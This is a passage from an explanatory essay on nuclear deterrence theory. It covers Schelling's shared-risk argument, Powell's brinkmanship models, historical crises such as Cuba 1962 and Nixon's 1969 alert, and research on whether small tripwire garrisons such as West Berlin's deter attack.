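This explanation fits minor aggression better than it may seem to, because the probability of war needed to deter an attacker is lower when the prize is smaller. A risk of just over 1 percent is enough to stop an attacker who stands to lose 100 from taking a gain of 1. A small chance of accidental war could therefore deter the small steps that critics expected, for which deliberate retaliation is least believable. But a small step probably also creates less tension than a large one, and so less danger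 of an accident. Whether the explanation works depends on whether the gain or the risk falls faster as the steps get smaller, and Schelling gave no way to tell.

The unspoken threat should also stay credible longer than a deliberate one. An attacker can quickly lose belief in a government's resolve when provocations go unanswered, but Schelling argued that an attacker learns much less about the chance of accidental war from an uneventful crisis. Surviving a game of Russian roulette is likewise little reason to think it is safe.

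He was right that such experience counts for little, but it does matter somewhat if the adversary is unsure of the odds. If Soviet leaders think the chance of accidental war in a crisis is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent, their average estimate is 5.5 percent. After five crises without war it should fall to about 4.4 percent, and after ten to about 3.5 percent. The decline is slow, but a power that gets away with enough small provocations could eventually conclude that crises are fairly safe.

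Even if Schelling's explanation is correct, it does not vindicate the policy of 1954. The risk he described comes from nuclear forces on alert, crises and fighting, and it would have existed even if Dulles had never made his speech. It probably depended more on the measures of the later 1950s than on those of 1954, because the Strategic Air Command's fifteen-minute alert and the fail-safe flights date from 1957 and 1958. The New Look also cut the conventional forces that could have turned a small Soviet attack into a dangerous fight. An attacker who takes undefended territory may cause alarm, but does not have to worry that a local battle will get out of hand.

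The evidence that Soviet leaders thought this way is thin. Schelling described what they might have perceived but did not cite anything they had said about particular decisions. Khrushchev and Gromyko spoke publicly about accidental war, but they were criticizing American bomber flights and had an interest in making the flights sound dangerous. Soviet leaders may also have had little wish to attack.

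The danger of accidental war can deter defenders as well as aggressors. Schelling warned that the Soviet Union could use the same tactic, and that some of its provocations might make sense only as attempts to frighten the West with a shared risk. If an attacker arranged his advance so that even local resistance seemed likely to set off a larger war, defenders would be less willing to resist. Khrushchev's ultimatums over Berlin can be read this way, since they left Western governments to decide how much danger the city was worth.

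## Whether governments can raise a shared risk on purpose

Schelling's tactic works, for Khrushchev or for an American president, only if a crisis carries a real danger of a war that neither government wants, the other side notices that danger, and leaders are able and willing to increase it by degrees. Schelling explained at length where the danger might come from, but he gave few examples of a government that had raised it deliberately and got its way. Later scholars have looked for the missing evidence in formal models, declassified documents and statistics on past crises.

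### Powell's models of a crisis

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's argument into a series of games. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) models a crisis as bargaining between two states, each uncertain of the other's resolve. On its turn, a state can quit, which gives the other side what it wants, or escalate, which raises the risk of a war disastrous for both.

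Resolve here means the highest risk of disaster a state would run to win. It is the attacker's threshold from the earlier example, *G*/(*G* + *H*), applied to both sides, where *G* is what a state gains by winning instead of quitting and *H* is what it loses in a disaster compared with quitting. Soviet resolve is therefore about 9 percent. If the damage to its reputation counts, the United States would lose 30 by giving way and 100 in a war, so *G* is 30, *H* is 70 and its resolve is 30 percent. Without the reputational damage, its resolve would be only 10 percent, almost the same as the Soviet figure.

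Suppose that each step of a crisis is more dangerous than the one before.

| Step | Whose decision | Risk of war if it escalates | Highest risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet Union | 2% | 9% |
| 2 | United States | 4% | 30% |
| 3 | Soviet Union | 6% | 9% |
| 4 | United States | 8% | 30% |
| 5 | Soviet Union | 10% | 9% |

If both governments know these figures, the crisis never starts. Soviet leaders would refuse step 5 even if it were certain to win, so the United States knows that it can win by taking step 4. Soviet leaders expect this, so they would not take step 3, which would expose them to a 6 percent risk for no gain. They would quit after step 2, which the United States would certainly take, so they have no reason to begin, and the side with more resolve gets its way without running any risk.

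A crisis requires doubt about the other side's resolve. Suppose Soviet leaders think they may be facing an irresolute American government that would lose only 3 by giving way, and so would not run a 4 percent risk. By the same arithmetic, a challenge is worth making if they think the chance of facing the resolute government is below about 57 percent. If they guess wrong, they back down after the American response, but by then both countries have run a risk of about 6 percent.

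The less resolved side can also win. If the irresolute government would lose 5 by giving way, it too will run a 4 percent risk to make the Soviet Union quit. Both kinds of government then escalate at step 2, so Soviet leaders learn nothing about which kind they face. Taking step 3 to find out is worthwhile only if they think the chance of facing the resolute government is below about 20 percent. Otherwise they give way to a government whose resolve may be only 5 percent, although their own is 9 percent.

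These results limit how much shared risk can strengthen massive retaliation. More destructive weapons lower both governments' resolve but don't change which government has more. If each side would lose 200 in a war instead of 100, American resolve falls to 15 percent and Soviet resolve to about 5 percent. The outcome still depends on how much each side wants the territory and what each believes about the other. A president who cared little about Quemoy could prevail in a crisis over it only if Chinese and Soviet leaders cared less, or thought he cared more than he did.

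### Military power and risk

This example leaves out the strength of each side's army. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, wrote that standard accounts leave it out mostly by assumption, and thought this hard to reconcile with the choices leaders had faced in some actual crises. Sending more forces into a dispute makes a government more likely to win on the ground, but it also makes the fighting more likely to get out of hand.

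With this trade-off in the model, a challenger commits less military power the more likely it is that the defender has the greater resolve. A challenger who expects resistance also expects to bear whatever risk he creates, so he keeps it small, but one who expects the defender to back down can commit more power.

The trade-off also affects what kind of fighting breaks out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a challenger would gain 10 from a territory and lose 100 in a general war. A raid takes the territory 30 percent of the time and a full offensive 80 percent. If the raid carries a 0.5 percent risk of general war and the offensive 3 percent, the offensive is worth about 4.8 and the raid about 2.5, so the challenger launches the offensive. If a less stable nuclear balance triples both risks, the raid is still worth about 1.5 but the offensive is worth −1.7, so the challenger chooses the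 raid. Powell finds more generally that the more steeply the danger rises with the force a state uses, the rarer large-scale fighting becomes and the more common small-scale fighting becomes.

Schelling had left open whether an attacker's risk shrinks faster than his gain as his steps get smaller. In this example it does, since the raid carries a sixth of the offensive's risk but more than a third of its expected gain. If real crises are like this, the danger of uncontrolled war protects well against large attacks but poorly against the small, gradual encroachments that critics of the New Look predicted.

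*Threading the Needle* (2025) goes further, arguing that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary in a crisis if, among other things, it has a conventional option that can succeed while staying below the level of escalation it wants to avoid. If that is right, governments win crises partly by keeping the shared risk down.

### Limited retaliation

In *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, Powell also examined a rival solution to the credibility problem. A government that would never destroy all of an adversary's cities might deliberately destroy one target and hold the rest of its arsenal in reserve. The adversary can do the same. Each side tries to convince the other that more damage will follow, and the threat does not depend on either side losing control.

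Suppose each exchange does 5 units of damage to each side. The United States would lose 30 units by giving way, so another exchange is worthwhile if the chance that the Soviet Union will then quit is above 5/30, or about 17 percent. The Soviet Union stands to gain only 10 units, so it needs a chance above 50 percent. Neither side counts the damage it has already suffered, because it cannot undo it. As in brinkmanship, the side with more at stake can hold out longer, and the exchanges continue only while each side hopes the other is about to stop.

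Brinkmanship works only if leaders might lose control, while limited retaliation works only if they keep control after nuclear weapons have exploded on their territory. Powell argued in 1985 that if both sides' forces could survive an attack, rational leaders would always keep limited strikes limited. An uncontrolled war would then require someone to act irrationally, and if that is implausible, he wrote, "there is nothing to be left to chance". The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott quote this argument in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022/23) and also object to how Powell's later models treat risk. In those models the danger grows simply because the crisis goes on, whereas real leaders can choose to create it.

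They are equally skeptical of limited nuclear war. A leader whose country has just lost a city will want revenge, they argue, and is unlikely to weigh the next exchange as coolly as the strategy requires. No government has tried limited nuclear retaliation, so there is no direct evidence. The nearest large test, the American bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965 with conventional weapons, failed. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine quotes Schelling's later explanation that the United States had wanted to show it could tolerate more pain than the Viet Cong, "but they weren't rational". A simpler explanation, in Powell's terms, is that the Vietnamese communists had far more at stake than the United States did, and both sides probably knew it.

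### Eisenhower's advance authorizations

Eisenhower put part of the decision to use nuclear weapons out of his own hands. *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (National Security Archive, 1998) reports that in late 1959 he approved instructions giving top commanders advance authority to use the weapons in specified emergencies. The historian William Burr published the instructions, still partly censored, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001). He traces the policy to the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower authorized nuclear weapons for the air defense of American territory. A broader authorization followed in May 1957, and officials spent more than two years drafting the instructions to put it into effect.

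The commanders included those of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act if they could not reach the president and the Soviet Union or China had launched a nuclear attack on the United States, attacked a major American force, or begun a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied. For attacks overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional ones. In Burr's example, if Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany by conventional means, the European commander could have started using nuclear weapons himself.

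This is close to Schelling's idea. Even if Soviet leaders had been certain that no president would choose nuclear war to defend West Germany, such a war could still have started without the president choosing it.

But the authorizations covered only large attacks. The scenarios were written to rule out a nuclear response to minor encounters and incursions, the cases where critics doubted massive retaliation. Eisenhower also kept narrowing the terms. In June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He wanted wording that would prevent anyone from assuming authority through accident or misinformation, and the authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or his successor. The Atlantic commander's version, published by the State Department's Office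 of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told him to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

More awkwardly for Schelling's argument, Eisenhower kept the arrangement secret. He told Dulles that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one. Dulles had worried that they would leak to the allies, who might then restrict American weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Burr dates what may be the earliest published reference to the instructions to the early 1980s. Soviet leaders may have suspected such an arrangement, as any military planner would, but Eisenhower was not using it to frighten them. He wanted to ensure that a surprise attack would not go unanswered. According to the National Security Archive, presidents issued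 such instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange.

The authorizations show that the chance existed, at least for a war in Europe, but they are poor evidence that a president could use it to pressure an adversary.

### A stray aircraft and a secret alert

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off to meet him carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles because of the standard procedures for a nuclear alert. Pauly and McDermott take this well-documented near-accident from Sagan's research on nuclear accidents and use it to show how military routine raised the danger beyond what leaders intended. At nearly the same time, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without permission from Moscow.

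Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day. On the usual reading, the naval quarantine and the incidents around it had made the crisis seem to be slipping out of control, and he was less willing than Kennedy to bear the risk. This is probably part of the explanation, but the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had not planned for a pilot to get lost, and the incidents alarmed him too. When he learned that the Soviets had shot down an American aircraft, he chose not to retaliate. The danger that day seems to have pushed both leaders toward a settlement, rather than being used by one against the other.

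In October 1969 Nixon deliberately raised the nuclear danger to get the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam to settle the Vietnam War. He ordered a secret increase in the readiness of American nuclear forces that kept bombers on higher alert for nearly three weeks, as the National Security Archive's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* describes. Eighteen B-52s with thermonuclear weapons flew toward Soviet airspace, turned away and circled nearby. Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head at the Soviet ambassador and say that the president was out of control. The danger was real, since two bombers flew so close to each other that a classified Strategic Air Command report later called the operation unsafe.

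Nixon's attempt to frighten his adversaries by gradually and deliberately raising the risk of an accident did not work. Nguyen Co Thach, a North Vietnamese official, later said that his government had understood that Nixon wanted to seem unpredictable, and had seen that his ability to carry out threats was shrinking as American troops went home. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader. The people Nixon meant to frighten paid more attention to his motive than to the risk. One failure cannot refute Schelling's theory, particularly when North Vietnam had so much more at stake, but this is the case in which a leader followed his prescription most closely.

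### The choice that remains

Leaders in a crisis generally try to regain control. Eisenhower rewrote his instructions to prevent accidents, and Kennedy declined to retaliate for the loss of an aircraft. If a leader can always restore control, he has not left the outcome to chance, and an adversary who knows this has no more reason to fear him than before.

Pauly and McDermott build their article on a version of this objection. They point out that an accident does not start a nuclear war, because somebody has to decide to respond, even to the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon. They list civilian airliners that armed forces shot down in tense periods, including a Korean one over the Soviet Union in 1983 and an Iranian one over the Persian Gulf in 1988. None of these incidents led to a war between major powers, because governments chose not to fight over them.

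They sort Schelling's sources of danger by who still has a choice.

| Source of danger | Schelling's examples | What remains of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Accident, mechanical failure | The leader decides how to respond afterwards |
| Loss of self-control | Panic, madness, false alarms, misread intentions | The leader decides, but badly or on false information |
| Loss of control over others | Advance authorization, mischief | A subordinate or third party decides |
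| Limited war | Fighting that may spread | The leader decides, but so does the adversary |

Only advance authorization and mischief take the decision away from the leader altogether. In all other cases, they argue, the uncertainty comes from the leader. Angry people take more risks and expect to win, while frightened people are more cautious. People under time pressure rely on intuition, and many want revenge even when it gains them nothing. An adversary cannot be sure how a particular leader will behave under these influences, so a nuclear threat can be frightening even when the leader keeps full command of his forces.

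The article is theoretical. It draws on laboratory findings and illustrates them with historical episodes but runs no test of its own, and its evidence about emotion comes largely from people who were not deciding whether to start a nuclear war. It also exaggerates its distance from Schelling. The examples in the table's middle column, including panic, are his, and he wrote that a government might surprise its enemy because it might surprise itself. It also matters little to a frightened adversary whether a war would come from a faulty radar or a furious president.

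Pauly and McDermott's account is a bigger problem for the idea that leaders can raise the risk gradually. Nobody can raise a president's anger in small, controlled steps, as a driver can raise a car's speed. Pauly and McDermott expect emotion to produce tipping points, where little changes until some event causes a sudden large shift. The brink would then be closer to a cliff than to Schelling's slope. McDermott (2026) adds that newer weapons, including hypersonic missiles, leave less time for decisions and make misperception more likely.

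Other findings suggest that adversaries may not see the danger. Leaders tend to overestimate how much they control events, and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that they also overestimate how united and disciplined their opponents are. A government that sees a rival's every move as deliberate will interpret a stray aircraft as a provocation rather than a warning that the situation is getting out of control.

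Joshua Rovner pressed this point in a roundtable on the article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, 2023). He argued that the psychology limits the leverage a government can get from chance, and that it is hard to find cases in which targets understood such threats or took them seriously. He added that a government that resorts to them shows a lack of resolve, because it reveals that it is unwilling to make a clear threat. Schelling made almost the same complaint against vagueness, and Rovner applied it to Schelling's own idea. Pauly and McDermott replied that they agreed in principle but thought the net effect was still unclear.

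In his introduction to the roundtable, Jacques Hymans recalled Trachtenberg's work on July 1914, the crisis that theorists of accidental war cite most. Trachtenberg found little basis for the idea that mobilization schedules had overwhelmed the statesmen. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of strain and let events take their course. Other historians dispute this interpretation. If it is correct, theorists lose their best historical example of a great war that nobody chose, but the crisis still shows that a tired leader may stop trying to prevent one.

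The objection that governments can regain control of a crisis is weaker than it seems, because an adversary must still estimate the chance of war after both governments have done their best to avoid it. That chance may be small but not zero, which may be enough to deter small provocations. Deterring an adversary from seeking a larger prize requires a higher risk, and it is harder to believe that leaders who are trying to calm a crisis would leave that much danger in it.

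### Who wins nuclear crises

Statistical studies of crises might show whether states gain by running risks. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) started from brinkmanship theory and compiled 52 observations of states facing each other in nuclear crises. He found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way, even after allowing for conventional strength, and found some support for the idea that the side with more at stake tends to win. His explanation fits Powell's account of resolve. A larger arsenal can destroy more of the enemy's weapons and so reduce the harm the state would suffer. If the United States would lose 60 in a war instead of 100, its resolve in the example rises from 30 to 50 percent.

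In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behavior, and found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others. They argue in *Standoffs*, a chapter of a later book, that a coercer must be able to take what it wants by force or inflict unbearable pain without unacceptable consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons do neither well.

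These findings are compatible, because Kroenig compared nuclear powers with one another, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared them with non-nuclear states. The studies measured whether governments had nuclear weapons or how many they had, not whether they had deliberately raised the risk of war, so neither is strong evidence about Schelling's tactic. Kroenig's 52 observations come from only about twenty crises and count each pair of opponents from both sides, so they contain less information than 52 independent observations would. Rovner notes that critics have also found Kroenig's historical case studies unconvincing.

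Bell and Macdonald (2019) warn about selection effects in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, and Powell's model shows why they matter here. When both sides know who is more resolved, the less resolved side gives way and no crisis occurs. The crises in the data are therefore those in which one side misjudged the other's resolve or concealed its own. The link between stakes and victory may be considerably stronger in international politics than the crisis data suggest.

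Even when one side clearly has more at stake, that side is not always the defender. A government usually cares more about keeping what it has than its opponent does about taking it. But massive retaliation protected places that belonged to other people, and a local attacker might easily care more about them than the United States did. Beijing could reasonably claim to care more about Quemoy, which lies within artillery range of the Chinese mainland. The United States then had to hope that its reputation mattered as much to it as the island did to China, and that China knew this.

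### When both sides use the tactic

In Schelling's example, only one side uses a roulette box. If each government sets up a box with a 1 percent weekly chance of war and demands that the other give in, the chance of war over ten weeks almost doubles, to about 18 percent. Neither can end the danger by giving in. If one did, the other's box would stop, but its own would keep running until the other government met a demand that the first no longer had reason to make. In practice, someone would have to switch off a box, although the threat depends on the boxes being impossible to switch off.

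Janice Gross Stein made a similar point in the roundtable. The tactic succeeds when one side gives up control first and the other still has a chance to avoid disaster. If both give up control at the same moment, both are destroyed. A government can seldom be sure that it is moving first, especially if its opponent also knows the tactic.

Stein also examined the threats Russia had made during its war in Ukraine as of 2023. Russia had hinted at nuclear war several times, but it had not put its strategic forces on alert or taken tactical weapons out of storage. She therefore did not consider the war a fair test of Schelling's strategy, though it does suggest how reluctant leaders are to go beyond words, even in a war that matters greatly to them.

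The United States sent Ukraine steadily more powerful weapons, testing Russia's reaction each time, and signaled that it would answer a tactical nuclear strike with severe conventional force. But it had decided before the invasion not to send its own troops, because President Joe Biden believed that direct combat with Russia could lead to a world war. The shared risk therefore deterred him from fighting before Russia did anything to raise it.

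## Tripwire forces

A tripwire force is stationed in the path of a possible attack. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) use the term only for a force too small to stop an attack or slow it significantly, so it can deter only by making the attacker expect the sender's other forces to follow. Biden could keep American soldiers out of the war in Ukraine partly because no American unit stood in Russia's path.

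### How a small force can deter

Treaties leave governments ways out. The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide what help would be appropriate, and France found reasons not to meet its treaty obligations to Czechoslovakia in 1938. The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that a tripwire's purpose was to involve the nuclear powers outside the Continent through something stronger than a treaty. It wasn't needed to show that Soviet forces had crossed the border, since that would be obvious.

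In the earlier example, the United States lost 10 by giving up a distant territory and 100 by retaliating against a Soviet Union that could strike back, so it did nothing. Suppose it could also send an army to retake the territory, but would lose 25 by doing so. It would still do nothing. Now suppose it stations a small garrison in the territory, and that public anger and damage to its reputation would add 20 to its loss if it left the soldiers' deaths unanswered.

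| American response | Loss without a garrison | Loss with a garrison |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Send an army | 25 | 25 |
| Retaliate with nuclear weapons | 100 | 100 |

With the garrison in place, the United States prefers to send the army, and Soviet leaders can work this out in advance. The table leaves out the dead soldiers because the United States loses them whatever it does next, so a government that counted only future gains and losses would not treat their deaths as a reason to fight. The garrison matters only if it makes doing nothing worse for the United States, or if it starts a fight that the government then finds hard to stop.

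A president who doesn't retaliate for an attack on a tripwire force may lose office if voters are angry and want revenge. Reiter and Poast cite a survey about a hypothetical Iranian attack on American forces, in which a desire for revenge was a key reason people supported a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians.

A government's reputation may also suffer. An enemy that has overrun American soldiers without consequences has reason to think it can do the same to an American ally. Eisenhower made a similar argument when he called each retreat a triple defeat. A garrison makes that argument easier to believe, because Soviet leaders would not have doubted that Americans cared about their own regiments, even if they doubted that Americans cared about a distant island.

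Fighting may also begin before anyone in Washington has decided on it, because soldiers attacked abroad will usually shoot back without weighing the consequences. Schelling observed that nobody supposed Churchill had redone his calculations before promising to fight on the beaches. Once the soldiers are fighting, the president must reinforce them or accept their defeat, which is harder than declining to send them in the first place. This mechanism depends less on voters or prestige, but it removes only the decision to start fighting. The president must still decide whether to send an army, since the garrison's commander cannot do so on his own authority.

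Troops can also make an attack harder to disguise. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, imagines Soviet leaders advancing on West Berlin by steps too small to count as an invasion. They send advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades for training, then a division to keep order after incidents they staged. He argues that American troops in Western Europe worked like plate glass, because Soviet forces would have had to come in strength to get past them, making their intentions unmistakable. This counters salami tactics, but only where the troops are in the way.

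Like the New Look, tripwire forces appealed to governments because they saved money, since a few thousand soldiers cost much less than an army. Such a force is also too small to invade anyone, so it gives the adversary little reason to arm against it.

### The garrison in West Berlin

The usual example of a successful tripwire is West Berlin, a Western enclave inside East Germany. In *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*, George and Smoke (1974) describe the city as the starting point of all the most plausible scenarios for a major war. The Western powers kept as many as 12,000 troops there, about 7,000 of them American, far too few to defend the city.

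In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling wrote that the small American garrison in West Berlin could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". The soldiers represented the pride, honor and reputation of the United States, which had no graceful way to let them yield ground, and the city was too small for the West to ignore minor encroachments. For these reasons Schelling called West Berlin one of the most impregnable military outposts of modern times, and he noted that the Soviets had not dared to cross its frontier.

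Reiter and Poast object that this argument treats several motives as one. Anger and concern for reputation can lead to different responses. An angry public may want to hurt the attacker and then lose interest, while a government worried about its reputation might prefer to show its resolve somewhere safer.

They also doubt that the garrison had an attack to deter. Archives opened since 1966 indicate that neither Stalin, in 1948, nor Khrushchev, at any time up to the early 1960s, meant to invade the city. Soviet and East German officials discussed how to sustain the East German economy, stop people from leaving for the West, win Western recognition and perhaps close access to the city. They did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency. In the summer of 1961, as they prepared to close the border between East and West Berlin, their military discussions were about whether they could deter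 NATO.

This is good evidence that the garrison did not stop a planned attack, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. Officials seldom plan for things they consider out of the question, and the Western soldiers may have been one reason Soviet leaders ruled out an invasion. It is hard to tell from the archives whether those leaders were deterred or simply uninterested. Their preference for pressure that did not require killing Western soldiers, such as ultimatums, harassment on the access routes and a closed border, is at least consistent with a working tripwire.

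American leaders saw the soldiers' exposure as a danger as well as an asset. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, they recognized that deaths among the troops might draw them into a war they did not want, and they took steps to make such deaths less likely. They wanted to remain free to decide, as Eisenhower did when he narrowed his advance authorizations.

### One wire or several

In the simplest model, a tripwire makes any attack set off general war. If the tripwire fails, the attacker can do as he likes. Khrushchev claimed to have something like this. According to Slantchev, he told the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if a military confrontation broke out over Berlin.

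A government would be foolish to build a tripwire that set off general war automatically, because its warning system would sometimes give a false alarm and nobody could overrule it. An adversary who understands this will probably conclude that the response is not automatic. He will again ask whether a president would choose general war, which is the question the tripwire was meant to avoid.

Schelling instead compared the Western forces in Europe to a graduated series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of general war rising as the enemy moves from one wire to the next. In his account, the forces are a way of making the threat that leaves something to chance.

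Suppose an attacker wants a territory worth 10 to him and would lose 100 in a general war. The territory has three zones, and he needs five days to take each.

| Zone | Value to the attacker | Daily risk of general war | Risk over five days | Highest risk worth running | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border district | 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | Advances |
| Countryside | 3 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | Advances |
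| Capital | 5 | 2% | 9.6% | 4.5% | Stops |

The highest risk worth running is calculated as before, except that the attacker now also stands to lose whatever he has already taken. He takes the border district and the countryside but leaves the capital alone. A single tripwire would have kept him out altogether if he found it credible, and would have let him take everything if he did not. Graduated tripwires protect the places where fighting would be most dangerous and leave the edges exposed, much as Powell's model suggests for limited war in general. West Berlin had no outlying district that the West could lose without a dangerous fight, which may be why Schelling thought it so secure.

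On this account, tripwire forces deter because they would fight and the fighting could spread, even if nobody cared very much about the soldiers' deaths. Surveys of whether the public would want revenge therefore test only part of the argument for tripwires.

### Korea and Belgium

Reiter and Poast argue that tripwires fail for two related reasons. The garrison's deaths may not create a strong motive to intervene, and even if they do, an attacker may hope to win before help arrives. In this strategy, which scholars call a fait accompli, the attacker quickly takes and fortifies the territory, leaving the defender with the much harder job of driving him out. In the table of American responses, the United States sent an army because it would lose 25 by doing so and 30 by doing nothing. If a quick conquest raises the loss from sending the army to 35, the United States goes back to doing nothing,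 even though the garrison has been killed.

Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were as many as 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined, partly because the Americans would "interfere in case of hostilities". By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, and American officials were calling the reduced force a tripwire.

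Kim returned in 1950 and promised that the campaign would take only days. Stalin approved it in April, saying that the war should be quick and that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". North Korea attacked on 25 June. After the first reports of American losses, Stalin sent word that the sooner Kim liberated South Korea, the less likely the Americans were to intervene.

Reiter and Poast conclude that 20,000 troops deterred because they affected the local balance of power, and that a few hundred failed to deter because they did not. Stalin clearly paid attention to the number of American soldiers, but their withdrawal also suggested that the United States cared less about South Korea, so its credibility may have fallen along with its strength. Reiter and Poast consider a version of this objection based on a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the secretary of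 state, seemed to place South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. They cite records in which Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen", and point out that Stalin still worried about American intervention afterwards.

This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because a withdrawal is better evidence of a government's priorities than a speech. Other things had changed too. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and the communists had won the civil war in China. The remaining Americans were mostly there to train South Koreans, whereas a tripwire garrison is placed in the line of attack. Korea is therefore fairly good evidence that a reduced presence failed to deter, but weaker evidence that a deliberately placed tripwire would have failed.

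The Belgian case is hypothetical, since Britain had no troops in Belgium before the First World War. Germany's war plan required it to cross Belgium quickly and defeat France before Russia could mobilize. The Belgian chief of staff thought 60,000 men were needed to hold the fortress city of Liège, but only 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked. Liège fell on 17 August, two days later than planned. Reiter and Poast argue that a substantial British force would have ruined the timetable and so deterred the invasion.

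Reiter and Poast think that a token British force would not have deterred Germany in 1914. A tripwire only makes intervention more certain, and German generals already assumed that Britain would fight and expected its army to arrive too late. The same evidence weakens the complaint that Grey's vagueness in July 1914 caused the war, at least as far as the generals are concerned. But Reiter and Poast deliberately give more weight to Germany's military leaders than to its civilian ones, who may have cared more about keeping Britain neutral.

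Statistical work on deployments gives more support to stationing troops abroad. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence was stronger when a larger share of American military capabilities was on an ally's territory, and failed more often when a larger share was nearby but not on it. They argue that troops on the ground signal commitment, while forces offshore leave an adversary unsure of American intentions. Because their measure rises with the size of the deployment, the result does not show that a very small force on allied soil is enough.

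### Whether soldiers' deaths create a demand for war

Americans have not always wanted to fight after losing troops. Reiter and Poast point out that the deaths of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 did not lead to public demands for wider intervention, and that the United States eventually withdrew from both. In October 1941 attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

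These cases are imperfect because none of the victims were guarding an ally against conquest. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward ran experiments closer to the situation tripwire theory describes. The first, which they summarize in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Musgrave and Ward varied 15 features of the scenarios at random to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

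| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim country | No troops | About +3 |
| A few thousand US troops | No troops | About +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
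| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 |

A few thousand troops raised American support for intervention as much as tens of thousands did, which fits the idea that a tripwire can be small. But the increase was slight, and the prospect of heavy losses or failure reduced support several times as much. An attacker who looks likely to win quickly and inflict many casualties could therefore more than cancel the troops' effect.

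The scenarios mentioned troops the aggressor had not directly attacked, so they did not test the central claim about deaths. Musgrave and Ward tested that claim in a 2021 preprint, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*. In two experiments, hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and the results fit a desire for revenge better than concern about reputation. Their later article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), uses both kinds of experiment and concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

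In other surveys, deaths mattered somewhat more when a leader had already made a threat. Reiter and Poast describe an experiment by Michael Tomz in which a president threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. People disapproved of him more if they had read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain with the deaths of four pilots. Deaths may therefore make a promise harder to abandon while doing little by themselves to create demand for war.

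Leaders also influence how the public reacts. Rachel Stein, whom Reiter and Poast quote, describes the desire for revenge as a latent source of support that leaders can activate with the right rhetoric. If she is right, a garrison's deaths help a president who wants to fight more than they constrain one who does not. This is a serious problem for the theory, because a tripwire is supposed to constrain a reluctant president.

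Survey experiments cannot fully settle the matter, because reading about fictional deaths is a weak substitute for seeing real coffins, and an attacker has to predict what a president will do, not what the average respondent would prefer. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends the older view. It argues that even a small force ties the sender's hands, with or without nuclear weapons, because of nationalism, which it treats as universal among states. The experiments are evidence against a strong version of that claim for the United States, but they provide little evidence about how other countries would respond.

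### The Baltic deployments

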